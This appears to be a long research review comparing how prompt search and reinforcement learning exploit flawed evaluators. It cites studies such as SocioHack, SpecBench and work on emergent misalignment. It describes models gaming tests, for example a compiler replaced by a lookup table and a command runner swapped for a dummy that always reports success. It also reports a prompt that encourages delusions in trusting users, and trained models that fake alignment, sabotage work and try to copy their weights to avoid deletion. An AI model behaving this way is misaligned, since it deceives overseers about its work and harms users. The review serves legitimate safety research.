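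An unknown flaw poses a more basic problem, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that an evaluator's verdicts alone cannot show which of its accepted answers are wrong. Suppose an evaluator accepts two kinds of answer, but only one kind is correct. It gives the same rewards whichever kind that is, so the training records are identical in both cases, however complete the logs are. Telling the two cases apart requires independent checks of some accepted answers.

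The same reasoning applies to a prompt search that relies only on a judge's scores and comments, although a proposer with knowledge of the subject might detect some errors itself. Prompt search also needs a forecast based on how likely the proposer is to write an instruction for the exploit and how reliably the model follows it, rather than on Lyu and colleagues' exposure. Lyu and colleagues did not measure either of these in their audit.

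### What the rival views could accept

Someone who thinks prompt search is too weak for severe gaming could accept both propositions and keep much of their argument. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence that a trained model uses to infer which task it faces. Like Gan and colleagues, they conclude that no prompt can make a model perform some tasks, so prompt search cannot produce an exploit that requires a change to the weights. But someone who thinks prompt search is too weak would have to stop treating a small search as protection in general, because the common-flaw example requires only a modest change in the model's existing behavior.

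Someone who thinks a few edits are enough could readily accept that example, since the stock preamble in Wahi's field report was also easy for the model to produce. But they would be conceding that a short exploit, such as Lyu and colleagues' opening brace, is not necessarily easy to find.

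## Which method finds more exploits on an equal budget

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used the SocioHack benchmark to give each method the same number of attempts against the same flawed rules. Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in rules taken from real regulations, but it had no lead when the researchers had planted the loopholes themselves.

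### Loopholes in simulated regulations

SocioHack contains 72 simulated rule systems covering subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents and credit cards. The model reads the rules and how points are awarded, then writes a plan to earn as many points as it can, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and computes the score.

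The 32 Historical environments come from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed through amendments. Liu and colleagues removed these amendments and kept them as an answer key. In the airline environment, a traveller earns points for arriving cheaply, and one of the removed amendments covers "hidden city" ticketing, in which the traveller books a longer trip and gets off at the layover. The 20 Synthetic environments have planted loopholes, and the 20 Fictional ones retell the same cases in invented worlds, with the same rewards and possible actions.

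Every method used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and had 60 rollouts per environment. In reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO), the model wrote six plans in each of ten rounds, and training updated its weights after each round. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, called a patch, before the next round. IterPrompt gave the model the same growing list of patches but never changed its weights. Best-of-n generated all 60 plans at once, without patches. EvoPrompt kept a population of plans and made new ones by combining two high-scoring plans and altering the result.

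Recall is the share of known amendments that at least one of a method's plans would have called for. Precision is the share of its plans that match a known amendment. A judge model matched plans to amendments and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
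| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| IterPrompt | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning had the highest recall and the highest precision. The recall figures are consistent with ten amendments per environment, or 320 in total. If that count is right, reinforcement learning matched 196 amendments and best-of-n matched 172, a difference of less than one per environment.

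The lead is small but probably not due to chance. Liu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on three of the environments with five strengths of KL penalty. Changing the strength made little difference on average, but recall in a single environment typically varied by about 9 points between these runs. If the other methods and environments vary as much, the difference between two methods over 32 environments has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with a lead over best-of-n of 7.5 points.

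It is less clear how much of the lead comes from updating the weights. In the first round, before any update, reinforcement learning and IterPrompt use the same model and the same rules. Yet the first successful strategy that reinforcement learning found in each environment matched 44% of the amendments on average, while IterPrompt's matched 32%. If these first strategies mostly came from the opening rounds, about two thirds of the final gap existed before training could have had much effect, and some other difference in the set-up must explain that part. After the first strategy, reinforcement learning added 17 points of recall and IterPrompt added 11, which suggests that the updates helped. Best-of-n added 20, though it started lower.

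Reinforcement learning and IterPrompt produced historical plans of about equal quality. On a scale from 1 to 4, a judge rated reinforcement learning's plans 2.59 for specificity and 2.80 for feasibility, and IterPrompt's 2.58 and 2.78. EvoPrompt's plans scored higher for severity but only 1.91 for feasibility. Liu and colleagues attribute the low feasibility score to invented institutional details.

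The model mattered at least as much as the method. With four other open models, the same training procedure reached 46% to 52% recall on the historical rules, less than best-of-n achieved with the original model.

### The 25-fold gap

In one of the paper's environments, about engagement on social media, reinforcement learning's best score was about 25 times IterPrompt's 720 points. The scoring gives a point for every thousand views, so a plan can score far higher without exploiting more loopholes if the simulator assigns it a huge audience. The comparison is also with IterPrompt, which had the lowest recall of any method on the historical rules.

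In other environments, training added nothing to the best score. Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs to 100 rounds. The best airline plan came in the first round, before any update, and the best credit card plan came one round later, but the best government procurement plan took about 50 rounds. Recall is therefore a better basis than peak scores for comparing the methods across environments.

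### Why the lead disappears on planted loopholes

On the Synthetic environments, EvoPrompt and reinforcement learning were practically tied. On the Fictional ones, best-of-n finished 8.5 points ahead of reinforcement learning.

The methods differ less in environments with a planted loophole than on real regulations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the number of weaknesses available. Real regulations tend to have many, so a method gains by adapting each time a patch closes one. An environment with a planted loophole has little left to find once a method has found it, so recall levels off early and the methods have less room to differ.

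This would explain a tie, but not why reinforcement learning fell behind. On the Fictional environments, its recall rose only from 50.6% after five strategies to 52.1% at the end, while best-of-n rose from 54.3% to 60.6%, so there were more exploits to find. The patches may have held reinforcement learning back, because a plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Once a patch covers one version of a loophole, reinforcement learning has to move away from that loophole, whereas best-of-n can return to the same weakness in many forms. Consistent with this, 32.6% of reinforcement learning's distinct Fictional plans matched no known amendment, compared with 10.8% of EvoPrompt's. These unmatched plans may include new loopholes as well as plans that exploit nothing.

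The ranking also changed with the environments' wording. The Fictional and Synthetic environments have the same underlying loopholes, but best-of-n scored 16 points higher on the Fictional versions, while reinforcement learning scored about the same on both. Neither ranking is strong evidence about the methods in general.

Training also seems to teach a model some general skill at finding loopholes, an advantage that the equal-budget comparison leaves out. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the historical rules, then tested it on the planted loopholes. Its best checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) beat direct training on those environments by more than 15 points and scored higher than every method in the table. This isn't a fair comparison on 60 rollouts, because the model had already trained on the historical rules, and picking the best checkpoint inflates its score.

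The other methods could not accumulate such a skill, because each search started afresh in every environment and produced plans for that one set of rules. Liu and colleagues adapted EvoPrompt, originally a prompt optimizer, to evolve plans instead. None of the methods had a proposer like GEPA's, which reads about earlier attempts and writes general advice into a reusable system prompt. Such a prompt might tell the model to look for thresholds, vague definitions and penalties that are easy to avoid, and it could carry over to new rules. SocioHack therefore shows reinforcement learning beating repeated sampling and a simple evolutionary search on real regulations, but it does not test the kind of optimizer people have in mind when they worry about a few text edits.

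A model might refuse a reusable prompt of this kind, depending on how the proposer phrased it. When Liu and colleagues asked the model outright to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. It almost never refused when they asked it to maximize points, although many of the resulting plans exploited loopholes. An optimizer that presented an exploit as advice about scoring would probably cause few refusals.

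### GEPA against reinforcement learning on flawed rewards

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll provide a closer test of prompt search by running GEPA and reinforcement learning on three deliberately flawed reward functions.

The simplest environment uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.

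In the second environment, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their floor tiles are tracking them. The model also sees notes on past conversations, which show whether the user tends to trust AI advice blindly or check it with other people. It earns a reward for encouraging the delusions of trusting users but not those of sceptical ones.

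In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice", and then criticizes its own chain. Another language model reads the criticism before grading the result. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the model gains by insisting that its work is sound.

GEPA found prompts that made the model game the reward frequently in all three environments. Some of these exploits were fairly elaborate. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to search the notes for signs that the user consulted professionals or cross-checked facts. If it found them, it should debunk the user's suspicion, and if the user acted on advice without review, it should confirm the suspicion with technical-sounding evidence. GEPA had worked out a rule that depended on the user's history, from the rewards and example conversations alone.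 (The prompts usually described such exploits in plain English, which makes them easier to catch.)

In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning obtained, even though every exploit can be described in a few sentences, which should suit prompt search. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that GEPA may also miss strategies because it makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

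They tested a remedy that helps separate these two explanations. They first trained a model on the same task with reinforcement learning, then gave GEPA examples of this "teacher" model's work. This closed part of the gap in reward, even when the examples included only the teacher's answers and not its reasoning. The examples can't have made the strategies any easier to express in a prompt, so at least part of the shortfall came from GEPA not finding them. The rest could come from either cause. The remedy doesn't save compute, because it requires the training run first.

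A lower reward also does not necessarily mean less gaming, because the rewards mixed legitimate work with exploitation. On the unhinted MMLU questions, for instance, the model earned its reward by answering correctly. A trained model could therefore earn more reward by doing the task better, exploiting the flaw more consistently, or both. Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models that gamed the reward at similar rates, so prompt search could match at least some of the gaming rates that training produced. Their results support an advantage for reinforcement learning more firmly in total reward than in gaming.

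### Raising scores on ordinary tasks

On tasks without a deliberately planted flaw, prompt search often comes out ahead. The six-task comparison with Qwen3 8B by Agrawal and colleagues gave these test scores, with 24,000 rollouts for GRPO on every task:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
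| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and by 19 at most. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO's weight updates used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the weights.

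Nearly all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its lead averaged only about 0.7 points. HotpotQA and HoVer both use systems that search for documents in several steps, and a good instruction about what to search for next can help on almost every question. GRPO has to learn such a habit through many small changes, and it gained just one point on HotpotQA. Instructions that help this broadly are probably rarer in competition mathematics, where GRPO won by 6 points.

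A small, simple prompt search can do well. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) kept a single prompt and had a teacher model repeatedly revise it after reading about the latest rollouts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, although GRPO did better on some tasks less suited to prompting.

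*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) reports something similar for a search that mainly revises one parent prompt. With the same cap on calls to the task model, this search solved at least as many runs as a version of GEPA with early stopping on four of five main tasks, and its typical run used less than half as many tokens. Only 2% to 15% of GEPA's tokens went to the proposer and the rest went to evaluating prompts, so comparisons that count rollouts and ignore the proposer's calls, as most do, leave out little of the token use.

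In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed the whole search. It used the same number of calls to the task model as GEPA and got better test results on mathematics, question answering and software tasks. The agent ran small tests of its ideas before a full validation, returned to earlier prompts when a line of edits failed, and watched for overfitting. It chose its final prompt based on the whole history of the search rather than the highest score alone. A capable proposer can thus make up for a small candidate pool, which weakens the argument that a search over a few dozen prompts must apply only mild optimization pressure.

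But a proposer can also misdiagnose what is wrong with a prompt. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. A different optimizer, which proposed explicit hypotheses about the fault and tested them in parallel, reached 87.6% from the same start. GEPA missed an available improvement of more than 60 points, so it could presumably also miss even a large flaw in an evaluator.

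### From raising scores to finding flaws

An optimizer that raises scores efficiently should also be efficient at exploiting flaws, because it can't tell the two apart. Using the proxy gap defined earlier,

rise in proxy score = rise in true quality + rise in proxy gap

An optimizer that has only its evaluator's score to go on can't tell whether a 5-point gain came from better work or from a larger gap between the score and the work's actual quality. Other things being equal, a method that needs few rollouts to find a helpful instruction will also need few to find one that raises the score without improving the work.

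*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a mild example. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt told the model to give only the final boxed answer and spelled out the formats that the grader expected, such as exact values instead of decimals. Part of the gain therefore came from formatting answers so that the grader accepted them, rather than from better reasoning. This is hardly reward hacking, since a right answer in the wrong format deserves credit. But the search fitted the prompt to the grader's formatting rules, and it would have fitted the prompt to an exploitable flaw in the same way.

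If an exploit turns up by chance in one of every 10,000 rollouts, either method has about a 91% chance of seeing it at least once in 24,000 rollouts and an 18% chance in 2,000. A proposer that reads only 737 rollouts, the most GEPA's proposer needed, has a 7% chance. Prompt search is therefore no better than reinforcement learning at finding a rare exploit by chance, and in practice it usually has fewer rollouts in which to find one. It is more efficient because the proposer needs only one successful example, or none if it guesses the exploit from the feedback.

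How well a language model guesses depends on what its training data covered. That data includes a great deal about searching documents and solving equations, so the model can often identify why an honest attempt failed. The data may also cover judges' tendency to favor long or confident answers, but it is much less likely to cover the fact that one particular judge accepts a lone opening brace. GEPA's results on ordinary tasks therefore probably overstate how quickly it would find an arbitrary flaw, and are a better guide to how quickly it would find a familiar one.

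Two methods can reach similar scores with very different amounts of gaming, as TextGrad and PrefPO did in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues. Wahi treats sample efficiency, feedback quality and the range of behaviour a method can reach as separate explanations for a result, each needing its own test.

Efficiency describes how fast a score rises, not where it ends up. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, training finished with more reward in two of three environments, and a developer who can run 24,000 rollouts for training will not stop at 2,000 just to keep the budgets equal. Prompt search could well be quicker to exploit a flaw that a proposer can recognize and describe, while a longer training run exploits others that prompt search never finds.

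## Whether gaming grows as text-level search runs longer

If gaming in prompt search is mild only because searches are short, longer searches should make it worse. Experiments can test this by keeping a model's weights fixed, running a search for many rounds, and checking whether true quality keeps up with the proxy score. Most such experiments revise essays, code or harnesses rather than prompts. In several, the proxy score rose further above true quality as the search continued. In one long search, gaming became less common, probably because the search selected winners using scores that the agent being revised could not see.

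### Revising a text against a judge

In 2024, two research groups found that a model can game a score within a conversation, without any change to its weights. This became known as in-context reward hacking. Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, but the engagement score did not measure toxicity. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the other group's paper, describes this experiment. Pan, He and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge and human readers would come to disagree about the same quality.

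The experiment started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, then revised the essay. This went on for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version on the same rubric, with three readers per essay.

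When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the revised ones much higher than the readers did. The readers' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the readers saw steady improvement. GPT-4 also overrated its own revisions, but the readers' scores for them rose in the later rounds.

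A separate copy of the GPT-3.5 judge saw each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. It was larger when both saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one. The inflated scores therefore seem to come mainly from the shared conversation. An optimizer such as GEPA normally scores each output separately, so it should avoid this failure. But five rounds were enough to produce a strong Goodhart effect, so short searches aren't necessarily safe.

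Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation over several turns, gave models feedback from incorrect test cases, so a model with a correct program had to leave it unchanged to stay correct. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong tests. Training on examples with such faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) suggests why the length of a run matters. Five models played a series of text games that contained an exploit, and kept their context from one game to the next. Three cheated, often only after winning and losing several games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. The other two never cheated in this set-up.

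If a search never gives up an exploit once it has found one, gaming will become more common over time even if no round is riskier than another. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of finding an exploit. The chance that the search has found one by round k is

1 − 0.98^k

That is 18% after 10 rounds and 87% after 100. Real searches won't have a constant rate, since some exploits are obvious and others take a long time to find. In SocioHack's long training runs, for example, the best plan for one set of rules took about 50 rounds to find.

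### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed much longer searches. The benchmark, from the company Weco AI, has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that check individual features. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

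A coding agent writes each version of the program, and an outer search decides which version to work on next. The study compared three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of versions and expands the one with the highest visible score. Linear revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program repeatedly but keeps the best version so far.

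More search did not close the gap. With the agents Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. It also grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear, but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap was large throughout and often grew.

No strategy was consistently the safest, though. Claude Code finished with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with several models, had its largest under AIDE. Strategy mattered less than the model's ability, and weaker models had larger gaps.

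A longer search can replace a real solution with an exploit. In one run, the task was to write a C compiler, and an early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

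Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This counts as reward hacking under the gap measure, although the agent may have tried to build a working database and failed.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when nobody has optimized against the visible tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the other suite did not cover.

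The gap also grows over a search partly because of how it is defined. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, so a gap can appear only once the agent starts passing visible tests. A falling hidden score, as in the lookup-table run, is much stronger evidence that more search has done harm.

Better visible tests narrowed the gap on some tasks. Adding tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. Incomplete tests therefore explain only part of the gap, and task difficulty probably explains some of the rest.

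### Fast kernels and slow training

An earlier version of the SpecBench study has clearer figures on the effect of search length. Three models each spent 100 steps optimizing GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Across the 43 tasks, the proxy score was the kernel's speed when run on its own, and the real measure was how fast a whole model trained with the kernel installed.

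The gap between the share of tasks with a proxy gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the first steps captured most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly exploited the proxy. A single edit can exploit the proxy, for instance by making a kernel fast only for the input sizes used in the speed test.

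This measure labels a kernel as hacked if it runs faster on its own but doesn't speed up training, so it can also count legitimate kernels as hacks. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5% of the total, which ordinary variation in timing could easily hide. The proxy success rate also can't fall over time, because the search keeps the fastest kernel it has found. The widening gap is good evidence that real gains did not keep pace with proxy gains, but it doesn't show how many of the later kernels were exploits.

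The researchers also tried having the agent review its own search history for signs of hacking. On the kernel tasks, the hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews and 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one. The rate was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance, so the drop at 15% looks more like noise than a real effect. Reviewing every significant gain in the proxy score lowered the rate to 59.1% on the kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. The hidden score for those problems simply used more test cases, so what the study counted as hacking there was closer to overfitting.

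### Pool size and distance

A larger search can pick a worse result even if it doesn't learn from one round to the next. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. A quick test on synthetic data was the proxy for a larger benchmark. The researchers formed pools of different sizes from programs that the models had written in a single attempt, then picked the program in each pool with the best quick-test score. In one collection of 114 programs, larger pools led to lower benchmark scores, because the program that did best on the quick test did badly on the benchmark. A second collection of 83 had no such program, and its benchmark scores rose with pool size and then levelled off.

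If one program in 114 is badly overrated, a pool of 10 random draws has about an 8% chance of including it, and a pool of 80 about 51%. More search therefore did harm only in the collection with such a program, and the study found no evidence that iteration itself was the cause.

A longer search can also move into a region where the proxy no longer works. *Janus* (2026) gives an example from protein design, where a model predicted how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein would glow. The model had learned from variants close to the natural protein. As the search moved away from these, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured score fell to about 2.9. This is extremal Goodhart, but the search was over protein sequences, so the result is weak evidence about how soon a prompt optimizer would reach such a region.

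Long searches don't always go wrong. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), Claude Code repeatedly rewrote agents, and the researchers tested the leading agent at several stages on tasks that the search had not used. On PaperFindingBench, a test of literature search, the score rose at every stage:

| Stage | Score on unused tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.048 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.255 |
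| Iteration 6 | 0.421 |
| Iteration 11 | 0.424 |
| Final winner | 0.470 |

These results are strong evidence against overfitting, but much weaker evidence against gaming the judge.

### Harnesses that suit one benchmark

A search over a whole harness can fit its scoring in more ways than a search over one prompt. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, compared four published methods for evolving harnesses. Each method started from the same harness and used the same fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same number of candidates. The search used 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers tested the final harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work. Their own method, RRSI (regularized recursive self-improvement), restricts which edits a search can make and keep.

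| Harness | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, same benchmark | Average on three new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All four earlier methods improved on new tasks from the same benchmark, so their gains did not come only from memorizing the tasks used in the search. But on the new benchmarks, Meta-Harness kept only a small gain, HarnessX gained nothing, and the other two did worse than the original.

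The text of the harnesses helps explain this. Meta-Harness had added 730 words of compulsory instructions. They first told the agent that its work would be graded against a strict rubric, then restated much of the grading scheme. TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words of procedures, some of which applied only to documents with tracked changes.

The comparison doesn't clearly show gaming in either harness. Meta-Harness took instructions to cite sources and recommend a fix from the grading scheme, and these may improve legal work even if they help little elsewhere. To show that they only raised the score, the same legal tasks would have to be graded by a different judge. The comparison also covers only finished harnesses, so it doesn't show when in the search the problem began.

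RRSI limits how many separate edits a candidate may contain. With T rounds in total, the limit in round t is

b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

rounded to a whole number. In the legal experiment it fell from three edits to one over 20 rounds, which made it easier to tell which edit had caused a change in the score.

Before any candidate runs, a second model reads its changes and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A check like this would probably have caught the answer key in Lumer and colleagues' research prompts, but it would be less likely to catch general advice that happens to score well with a judge.

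RRSI also estimates noise by running the unchanged harness several times. In the legal experiment, the tolerance was 0.4 points. A candidate can't replace the current harness if it scores more than 0.4 points below the best result so far, and a gain of less than 0.4 points doesn't by itself justify using more tokens. For a larger gain, a candidate may use up to 10% more tokens than the current harness, plus another 25% for every 100 additional rubric criteria it meets, out of about 14,100 verdicts. The search also tries to delete parts that have stopped producing gains.

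The researchers then removed these restrictions in groups. "Proposal limits" are the rules for which edits to try, and "acceptance limits" are the rules for which to keep.

| Version | Tasks used in the search | Average on three new benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
| No proposal limits | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No acceptance limits | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
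| Neither | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |

Versions with fewer restrictions scored higher on the search tasks and lower elsewhere. Search length can't explain the differences, because every version had the same number of rounds and candidates. When Xia and colleagues repeated the full search, the average on the new benchmarks was almost identical, at 43.7. RRSI's gains also held up in engineering design, where simulations rather than judge models did the grading. However, because the limits work in groups, these results don't isolate the effect of the leakage screen or the noise threshold.

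In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that evolved harnesses generalized only to a limited extent to tasks kept out of the search. They tested one of the four methods, AHE, on command-line tasks with three models. Sampling several answers and using the tests to pick one worked better than evolving a harness on the same budget. Evolution did help with long games, which give detailed feedback and leave more room for improvement.

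Loose restrictions don't always reduce accuracy, at least in a short search. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) let a model rewrite an entire small harness after seeing the harness's results on 12 software tasks. The rewritten harness solved 17 of 40 new tasks, while the original solved 2. A third harness, changed one part at a time with each change checked on separate tasks, solved 16. But the fully rewritten harness used nearly ten times as many tokens as the checked one, and when both ran on a stronger model, it solved 12 tasks while the checked one solved 15.

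An agent that can edit its own evaluator is a different case, because it can raise its score directly instead of searching for work the evaluator overrates.

### Agents that gamed less over time

The main contrary result comes from several of the researchers who built SpecBench. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a task using a score it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system then runs the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks, grades its solutions on private data, and keeps the rewrite only if the average private score has improved.

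The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on GPU kernels, a kind of task the outer loop had not used. They had 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train with it, and counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own and either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed.

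The starting agent hacked in 55% of the cases (about 21), the agent from step 47 in 39% (about 15), and the agent from step 85 in 32% (about 12). An agent that engineers had developed over two years hacked in 39%. If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 across the lineage would be roughly two standard errors, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though it could easily explain the last step, from 15 to 12. An agent could also lower its rate by speeding up fewer kernels, since only kernels that pass the 1.02 threshold count.

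Private grading is the most plausible explanation for the decline. An agent gained nothing from tricks that raised its visible scores but failed on private data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score. If the outer loop had selected on visible scores, it could have kept those rewrites and built on them.

The accepted rewrites may have helped too. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. The final agent also divides its effort among several strategies. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, which makes it easy to keep refining an exploit. Another new rule penalized candidates with unusually high scores, but it can't explain the decline because it never changed which candidate the agent chose. Srikanth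 and colleagues did not test the rewrites separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The decline is consistent with the earlier kernel study because the two studies lengthened different searches. In the earlier study, agents spent up to 100 steps optimizing against a visible proxy, and the gap widened. In the lineage experiment, every agent had the same 20 steps per kernel, and only the outer search over agents grew longer. That search selected for results that held up on private data.

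A prompt optimizer could do the same by choosing its final prompt using scores withheld from the proposer, as long as those scores come from an evaluator with different flaws.

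## Whether gaming spreads and lasts as it does after training

A prompt and a set of trained weights can lead a model to game the same judge equally often but cause different amounts of harm. The harm is smaller if the gaming stays within the task where it began, and if people can see and remove it without losing the real improvements. Prompts are easier to inspect and repair than weights, as long as somebody reads them. It is harder to compare how far the gaming spreads, because the main experiments on this concern training.

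### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

A model uses the same weights for everything, so a habit it learns on one task can show up on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the company's production coding tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize the outcome as strong and consistent misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers want. The model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged work.

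Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, used much more innocent material. Their dataset has 1,073 short conversations in which a user sets a small task and explains how the answer will be graded, for instance by checking for polite phrases. The assistant gives a poor answer that does well on the check. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a filter removed any that contained lies or dangerous advice.

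The researchers fine-tuned four models to imitate these answers. The models then exploited scoring methods they had not seen. They preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. In a chess environment, the trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games. GPT-4.1 also gave users harmful advice and was more likely to try to copy its own weights to avoid deletion.

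Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result with two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They used reinforcement learning alone, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, and never told the models that hacks existed. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, which defeated a group of tests they had designed to have no universal exploit.

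The cheating carried over unevenly to new environments. The models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. Scores on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic experiment stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training.

| Experiment | Training | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents about hacks, then reinforcement learning on production coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
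| Black and colleagues, a reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute | The same approach on open models and contest problems | Inconsistent |
| Taylor and colleagues | Imitation of harmless hacks on varied tasks | Clear in GPT-4.1 |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning alone, mostly on software tasks | Almost none |

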